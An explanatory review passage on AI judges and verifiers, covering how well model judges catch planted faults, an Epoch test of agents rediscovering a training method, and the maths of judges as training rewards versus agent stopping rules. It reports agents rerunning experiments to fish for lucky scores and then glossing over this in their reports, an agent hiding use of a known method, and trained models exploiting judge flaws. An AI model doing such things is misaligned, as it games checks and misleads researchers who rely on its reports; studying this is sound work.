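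Fourteen models scored the two versions of each pair separately. A judge passed only if it gave the original a higher score. The table shows how often four of the better judges passed. Faithfulness and groundedness concern whether the work matches the evidence behind it.

| Where the fault was | GPT-OSS 120B | GPT-5.3 Codex | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning: analysis | 57.5% | 30.0% | 40.0% | 15.0% |
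| Reasoning: structure | 48.3% | 37.9% | 41.4% | 20.7% |
| Reasoning: faithfulness | 38.0% | 19.7% | 33.8% | 21.1% |
| Tool use: structure | 36.4% | 63.6% | 90.9% | 81.8% |
| Tool use: faithfulness | 28.4% | 59.7% | 55.2% | 49.3% |
| Tool use: groundedness | 24.1% | 46.3% | 37.0% | 51.9% |
| Report: relevance | 43.1% | 39.7% | 39.7% | 29.3% |
| Report: faithfulness | 43.4% | 51.8% | 33.7% | 37.3% |
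| Report: expression | 43.3% | 43.3% | 36.7% | 26.7% |
| Report: synthesis | 65.5% | 55.2% | 48.3% | 48.3% |

Equal scores counted as failures, so a judge could score below 50% without preferring the faulty version. Qwen3 32B passed on none of the 140 reasoning pairs, presumably because it usually gave both versions the same score. A judge that does this still doesn't help find the fault.

Three of the four judges did best on the structure of tool use, although the percentages imply only 11 such pairs. They did worse at comparing what the agent had done or written with its evidence. No judge was best at everything. GPT-OSS 120B had the highest overall score on reasoning (45.7%) but only about half of GPT-5.3 Codex's score on tool use (27.3% against 54.5%).

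The faults a judge missed also depended on how much it read at once. Judges that scored a whole record or report tended to miss local problems, such as missing evidence or an agent that had stopped making progress. Judges that scored single steps or passages were more likely to miss shallow reflection or a report that had drifted off topic. Judging smaller pieces worked better overall, and when GPT-5.4 had a list of criteria to score, it raised the model's results from 37.1% to 55.7% on reasoning and from 38.0% to 55.3% on reports. Part of this gain may come from directing the judge to the altered passage, which nobody could do with an unknown fault.

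The judges did even worse when they had to pick the original from among four to seven faulty versions. The drop was largest for full records of an agent's work. An agent that wrote several papers and submitted the one its reviewer scored highest would face the same problem.

These results are compatible with those of Kirgis and colleagues, because a planted fault changes one passage of a long document, whereas the agents' papers had serious faults throughout. An automated reviewer may therefore correctly identify a weak paper but miss a single error that invalidates an otherwise good one.

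### An attempt to rediscover a training method

Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents in the shadow evaluation hid or misrepresented experiments in their papers. Subagents invented or misreported results five times, and the main agent caught every case. In October 2026 the research institute Epoch AI published a test with different results.

Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe how agents tried to invent a training method as good as one from a recent paper they had never seen. That paper, *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026), introduces SDPO, which trains a model on written feedback, such as error messages, as well as on whether an attempt succeeded. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 hours of GPU time, no internet access and a strong existing method to beat. The researchers measured how much of SDPO's improvement each agent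 achieved:

share of the gain = (agent's score − baseline score) / (SDPO's score − baseline score).

On a generous assessment, Sol's method achieved 35% of the gain. But it made training much slower, and some of the improvement came from rerunning the same experiment. Owen and Bye put the figure at 15% after correcting for both, and even that seems to have come from copying methods Sol already had access to. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Kirgis and colleagues note that Anthropic deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in advanced AI research, so its result may be weak evidence about current models in general.

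Both agents claimed more than this. They had repeated nearly identical training runs so that chance would sometimes produce a better score. If scores vary randomly with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the average, even if the method does nothing. Both agents recognised in their working notes that this would inflate their results. Fable 5 wrote that its reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its final report mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's didn't mention them.

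The reports also described the new methods in detail, though these contributed little, and barely acknowledged the earlier work behind them. Owen and Bye write that the reports were not directly untrue. The reports would still have misled a reader, and the researchers had to check every result themselves.

Here too, the agents acted against their own judgement by using reruns they knew were misleading. Owen and Bye think this was probably reward hacking, but they can't tell how much was deliberate. Sol had behaved much better in the shadow evaluation, where it stated its hypotheses in advance and reported a negative result. Perhaps it behaved worse in Epoch's task because it had a number to raise, and rerunning an experiment was an easy way to raise it.

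GPT-6 Astra, which came out after Epoch built the test, got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO. It had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, and it searched the code for the name "SDPO", but it never mentioned the method in its report. No model matched the original result, not even Fable 5 when the researchers gave it the paper. The test covers only one training method, so it can't show how agents would do on others.

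### Research with a target that a program can measure

Automated research has gone better where a program measures progress. Kirgis and colleagues list several examples from 2026. In one from Anthropic, agents looked for better ways to train a strong model under the supervision of a weaker one. They aimed to improve the strong model's performance, and did better than a limited human baseline. In another, the company Prime Intellect had agents speed up the training of a small language model, and reported that the agents beat the human baseline.

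Prime Intellect has also made 153 such runs, some lasting eight days, with 18 models, and describes the task as having a "tight feedback loop". An agent tries a change, trains the model and soon gets a measurement of whether the change helped. Because the agent can rely mostly on that measurement, it doesn't need to be a good judge of its own research. These projects are therefore weak evidence that agents can assess their own progress well.

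Epoch's agents also had a measurable target, so it matters how carefully someone measures the result. *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* covers a contest to train an image classifier as fast as possible, in which each solution's score is its average over 200 runs. Averaging cuts the random variation to about a fourteenth of that in a single run, so an agent gains very little from one lucky run. Claude Fable set a new record. Most of Opus 4.8's and GPT-5.5's gains came from shortening the training schedule.

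Success at such tasks may not carry over to less structured research. METR (2026), an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, warns that agents could solve many "textbook" or "toy" problems and still be unable to improve the highly optimised methods that leading developers use. Prime Intellect likewise has no strong conviction that methods from its contest would work for training larger models.

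## The same judge used in training and in an agent loop

A judge with the same error rates in both settings can be useful as a training reward but unreliable inside an agent, or the reverse. The judge from the earlier examples accepts 80% of right answers (TPR 0.8) and 20% of wrong ones (FPR 0.2). In this example, it judges a model that gets only 10% of its attempts right.

### The judge as a training reward

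The model writes ten answers to a question, and one of them is right. With an answer key, the right answer would score 1 and the others 0. Training subtracts the average of 0.1, so the right answer gets +0.9 and each wrong one −0.1. The judge gives the right answer 0.8 on average and each wrong one 0.2. The average is then 0.26, so the right answer gets +0.54 and each wrong one −0.06. Both are 60% of the answer-key values, which matches the 1 − 2e rule for e = 0.2.

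So the model should learn in the right direction, only more slowly, even though most of the answers the judge accepts are wrong. Out of 100 answers, the judge accepts 8 right ones and 18 wrong ones. But it rejects the other 72 wrong ones, so each wrong answer is much less likely to earn a reward than a right one.

This works only if the judge's errors are independent and don't favour any kind of answer. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which judges that were right 81% of the time or less made the trained model worse, while judges that were right 92% of the time or more improved it. Yet by the calculation, the judge in the example should help even though it is right only 80% of the time. The difference is probably that the real judges' errors followed patterns. When other researchers flipped the rewards at random on 40% of the questions, Qwen2.5-7B still rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500,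 against 75.9% with correct rewards. But Llama 3.1 8B collapsed with only 30% flipped, so even random errors can make training fail rather than just slow it down.

### The judge as a stopping rule

Now let an agent use the same judge, with no training. It makes an attempt, asks for a verdict and stops at the first accepted answer. As before, only 31% of the answers that the judge accepts are right, so whenever the agent stops, its answer has a 69% chance of being wrong. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the general formula for up to N attempts:

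chance of returning a right answer = (a / s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N).

Here *a* is the chance that an attempt is right and accepted (0.08), and *s* is the chance that it is accepted, right or wrong (0.26). The second factor is the chance that the judge accepts an attempt within N tries, and only that factor grows with N.

| Attempts allowed | Judge accepts something | Returns a right answer | Returns a wrong answer | Right among accepted | At least one of N attempts would be right |
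|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 8% | 18% | 31% | 10% |
| 3 | 59% | 18% | 41% | 31% | 27% |
| 5 | 78% | 24% | 54% | 31% | 41% |
| 10 | 95% | 29% | 66% | 31% | 65% |
| 20 | 99.8% | 31% | 69% | 31% | 88% |

Extra attempts still help. With ten attempts, the agent returns a right answer 29% of the time, nearly three times as often as a single unchecked attempt would be right. But it also returns a wrong answer 66% of the time, whereas an agent with one attempt would usually report that it had no answer.

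A stricter judge changes this a good deal. Iyengar shows that false acceptances can lower the success rate by at most the number of attempts times the judge's false positive rate (FPR), compared with a judge that accepts as many right answers but no wrong ones. With five attempts and an FPR of 1%, the loss is at most 5 percentage points.

### Why later acceptances are less reliable

The table assumes that every task is equally hard. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, tested what happens when tasks differ in difficulty. They had models write many solutions to each problem in HumanEval and in MBPP, a similar set of short Python problems. They accepted programs that passed the original tests, and used a much larger set of hidden tests to determine which programs were right. One program that was supposed to return the positive numbers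 in a list would turn 2.5 into 2, but it was accepted because the original tests contained only whole numbers.

Among programs that passed the original tests, those written by weaker models were more often wrong. For some models, the share of passing programs that were correct was lower than GPT-4o's accuracy on a single attempt, so those models couldn't match GPT-4o however many attempts they made.

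The researchers also added a penalty for returning a wrong program. When that penalty was four times the reward for a right program, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models in the main comparison, even when computing time was ignored. With a high enough penalty, the best number of attempts was zero.

Programs accepted on later attempts are less trustworthy, even though the attempts are independent, because programs for easy problems are usually accepted early, which leaves mostly hard problems for later attempts. Stroebl and colleagues describe this with a simple model, using rates they measured for Llama 3.1 8B. Llama gets 87% of attempts right on the easy problems, which make up 58% of the total, and 13% right on the hard ones. Every right program passes the tests, but so do 25% of wrong ones. By those figures, about 16% of the programs accepted on the first attempt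 are wrong. After one rejection, there is an 83% chance that the problem is a hard one, and 42% of the programs accepted on the second attempt are wrong. On the third attempt, 58% are wrong. If accepting a wrong program does as much harm as accepting a right one does good, the agent should stop after two attempts.

These are small programming tasks with tests written by people, and the models are from 2024 or earlier. The rise was also much less steep for some models than for others, and Stroebl and colleagues couldn't explain why.

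Iyengar found the same uneven difficulty in mathematics. Llama 3 8B was right on 27% of its attempts at 128 competition problems. If all the problems were equally hard, ten attempts would include a right answer 96% of the time. They actually did so 61% of the time, because the model almost never solved 44 of the problems. Adding a second model may not help much, since Gemma 7B tended to do badly on the same problems. Iyengar's method for dividing a budget between attempts and checks came within 0.8 points of the best split in hindsight, but it needs a trial set with known answers.

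### One verdict or many

Training uses many verdicts on similar answers, whereas an agent in a loop acts on a single verdict. Each independent acceptance multiplies the odds that an answer is right by TPR/FPR, which is 4 for this judge. An answer that starts with a 10% chance of being right has a 31% chance after one acceptance, 64% after two and 88% after three. An agent could therefore require three acceptances, but it would need about 17 attempts on average to produce an answer that received them.

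But a judge tends to make the same mistake each time it sees the same answer, and other judges often make it too. Iyengar found that a third of the wrong answers to MATH-500 problems were accepted by at least six of eight model judges. If a judge accepts a wrong answer every time, three acceptances are no better evidence than one.

A majority vote can lower the share of accepted answers that are right. Suppose the judge always accepts the same 80% of right answers. A quarter of the wrong answers are convincing, and it accepts each of those on 80% of readings and always rejects the rest. One reading gives the same rates as before, a TPR of 0.8 and an FPR of 0.2. Taking the majority of three readings leaves the TPR at 0.8 but raises the FPR to 0.224, so the share of accepted answers that are right falls from 31% to 28%. In general, extra votes lower that share when they raise the FPR by a larger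 factor than the TPR. The judges in Iyengar's data met this condition on MATH-500 but not on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

### A flaw that training can find

Repeated verdicts don't remove a shared error in training either, and there the model can learn to produce answers that trigger it. Suppose one answer in 10,000 contains some nonsense that the judge always accepts. This hardly changes the judge's FPR, and in the agent loop only about one accepted answer in 2,600 would contain the nonsense. But in training, an answer with the nonsense gets a reward of 1 every time, while a right answer gets 0.8 on average, so training pushes the model towards the nonsense.

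The table uses the earlier rule for an ideal update, which multiplies the probability of each kind of answer by exp(reward/β). Here β = 1 and the rewards are averages.

| Updates | Right answers | Nonsense | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0.01% | 0.26 |
| 10 | 97% | 0.7% | 0.79 |
| 20 | 95% | 5% | 0.81 |
| 30 | 71% | 29% | 0.86 |
| 40 | 25% | 75% | 0.95 |
| 50 | 4% | 96% | 0.99 |

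Accuracy would have approached 100% without the nonsense. Instead, training appears to succeed for the first 20 updates, then accuracy collapses while the reward keeps rising. Making the nonsense ten times rarer would delay the collapse by only about 12 updates. Real training steps are much smaller than these, so the table shows the order of events but not how many updates each would take in practice.

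In an October 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who helped found OpenAI, said that he and his colleagues were training a model with a language model's scores as the reward when the reward suddenly jumped to a perfect score. The judge was giving 100% to answers that began sensibly and then turned into "dhdhdhdh". He argued that training against a model judge is almost certain to find answers that fool it, so it may work for 10 or 20 steps but not for 100 or 1,000.

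His claim follows if the judge has a flaw that the model can discover and that earns more reward than a right answer. It doesn't follow from the judge's error rate. If the errors were independent, the model would have no pattern to exploit, and training could continue. A type of wrong answer that the example judge accepted half the time would earn 0.5 on average, less than a right answer, so the model should not learn to prefer it. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment consistent with this. When a checker always accepted answers containing the word "python", the trained model's accuracy was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a clean checker. The model did not exploit a similar flaw that worked only half the time.

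The step counts in their review are more encouraging than Karpathy's. In one study, researchers planted eight biases in judges. Models began to exploit six of them after 68 to 478 steps and never exploited the other two. In another, five of ten training runs on mathematics collapsed, mostly because the model learned to return empty answers, a habit that became fixed within about 170 steps. So some judges last well beyond 20 steps, and collapse isn't inevitable. But Zhou's model widened the gap between pass rate and accuracy in only two rounds.

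Karpathy also doubted that retraining the judge would solve the problem, because the new judge would have other weak spots, though perhaps harder ones to find. The study with the empty answers supports both points. Retraining the judge on known weak spots prevented all eight of the collapses seen across two sets of problems, but a fresh search then found other inputs that made the retrained judges accept 9% to 31% of wrong answers. Under the calculation above, those rates are too low for the inputs to beat right answers, which may be why the runs stayed stable.

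### What an agent can add to the verdict

An agent can look for evidence that the judge didn't have by running a test, looking up a source or asking a person. Suppose it tests each answer the judge accepted, and the test passes 95% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones. If the test's mistakes are unrelated to the judge's, 89% of the answers that pass both checks are right, up from 31% with the judge alone.

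But if the agent based the test on the same misunderstanding as the answer, the test might pass 60% of the wrong answers the judge accepted, and only 41% of the answers that passed both the judge and the test would be right. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), which describes research in economic theory with model agents, gives two examples of errors that could get through its checks. The model that proposes a proof and the model that attacks it may both accept a false lemma, and a numerical check may confirm a claim only for the one set of random numbers it used.

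Agents can also exploit a judge. *Valid Stopping in Adaptive Generator-Verifier Loops* (2026) notes that a model shown earlier verdicts can adapt its next attempts to the judge's weaknesses. A judge that is reliable on isolated answers may then accept more and more wrong ones. The paper develops a stopping rule that limits the chance that the first accepted answer is wrong. Unlike a trained model, an agent with unchanged weights doesn't carry these adaptations over to its next task unless it keeps notes.

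Many agents also repair a rejected answer instead of starting again. Wu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?*, write α for the chance that a repair fixes a wrong answer and β for the chance that it spoils a right one. If the agent repairs its answer in every round, the share of right answers moves towards

α / (α + β).

With α = 0.2 and β = 0.1 the limit is 67%, so an agent that starts at 90% accuracy falls to about 71% after five rounds. The limit is also the break-even point for self-correction. The judge's errors make it harder to tell whether an answer's chance of being correct is above or below that point, but they don't change the point itself.

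Wu and colleagues warn that the judge's acceptance rate can rise while the answers get worse. That can't happen if the judge is better than chance and its TPR and FPR stay fixed. In the example, the acceptance rate would then fall from 74% to 62%. But it would rise to 77% if the repairs made wrong answers convincing enough for the judge to accept 70% of them. In a deliberately difficult test on school mathematics, their rule for when to stop beat five compulsory repairs by 60.6 points and made 0.72 repairs on average. Much of that gain probably came from leaving right answers alone. The rule needs up to 300 labelled examples of answers before and after repair.

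### Ten steps in a row

Longer tasks give a judge more chances to be wrong. Suppose a task has ten steps, each depending on all the earlier ones, and the agent retries each step until the judge accepts it. The table assumes that the agent has unlimited attempts, that the chance of accepting a wrong step is the same at every step and independent of the other steps, and that the agent never discovers an earlier mistake.

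| Attempts right at each step | Accepted steps that are right | All ten right, with judge | All ten right, one unchecked attempt per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 97% | 76% | 35% |
| 60% | 86% | 21% | 0.6% |
| 30% | 63% | 1% | 0.0006% |
| 10% | 31% | about 1 in 130,000 | 1 in 10 billion |

The judge helps in every row, but only an agent that is already good at the steps finishes the task reliably.

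These figures depend heavily on the assumption that steps succeed or fail independently. Suppose the agent in the second row either understands the request and gets every step right, or misreads it and gets every step wrong. If it understands 86% of requests, it completes 86% of tasks instead of 21%, with the same reliability at each step. Real tasks probably fall somewhere between these two cases.

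Letting the agent start again also helps. If the judge checks the finished task with its usual error rates, and the agent repeats the whole task after each rejection, the share of accepted results that are right rises from 21% to 52% in the second row. This takes about three full runs on average, and it isn't possible if a step can't be undone, such as sending a payment.

### The two uses compared

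| | Training reward | Agent loop |
|---|---|---|
| Do errors average out? | Yes, over many answers, if they are unrelated. Errors that favour one kind of answer remain. | Not within a task, because one false acceptance can end it. |
| How hard does the model optimise against the judge? | Often for hundreds of steps, and the weights keep whatever earned a reward. | For the attempts at one task, and harder if the model sees the verdicts. |
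| What new evidence arrives? | None, unless someone supplies answers, tests or a better judge. | Test results, documents and replies from people, if the agent looks for them. |
| Can a mistake be undone? | Yes, by returning to an earlier copy of the model, once somebody notices. | Often for an edited file, but not for a sent email or payment. |
| How do errors build up? | Each update changes the answers that the judge sees next, so a rare flaw can spread. | A wrong step spoils the steps that depend on it, so the chance of success shrinks with each one. |

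A judge that works better in an agent loop can be worse for training. A second judge might also accept 80% of right answers but only 1% of wrong ones, always of the same kind. In the agent loop, about 90% of the answers it accepts would be right, compared with 31% for the first judge. In a long training run, the first judge's random errors would mostly slow the model's learning, while the second judge would reward that kind of wrong answer more than a right one. Gupta and Joshi found no training studies of judges for agents or long tasks, so the comparison still rests on calculation and on separate experiments with different judges.
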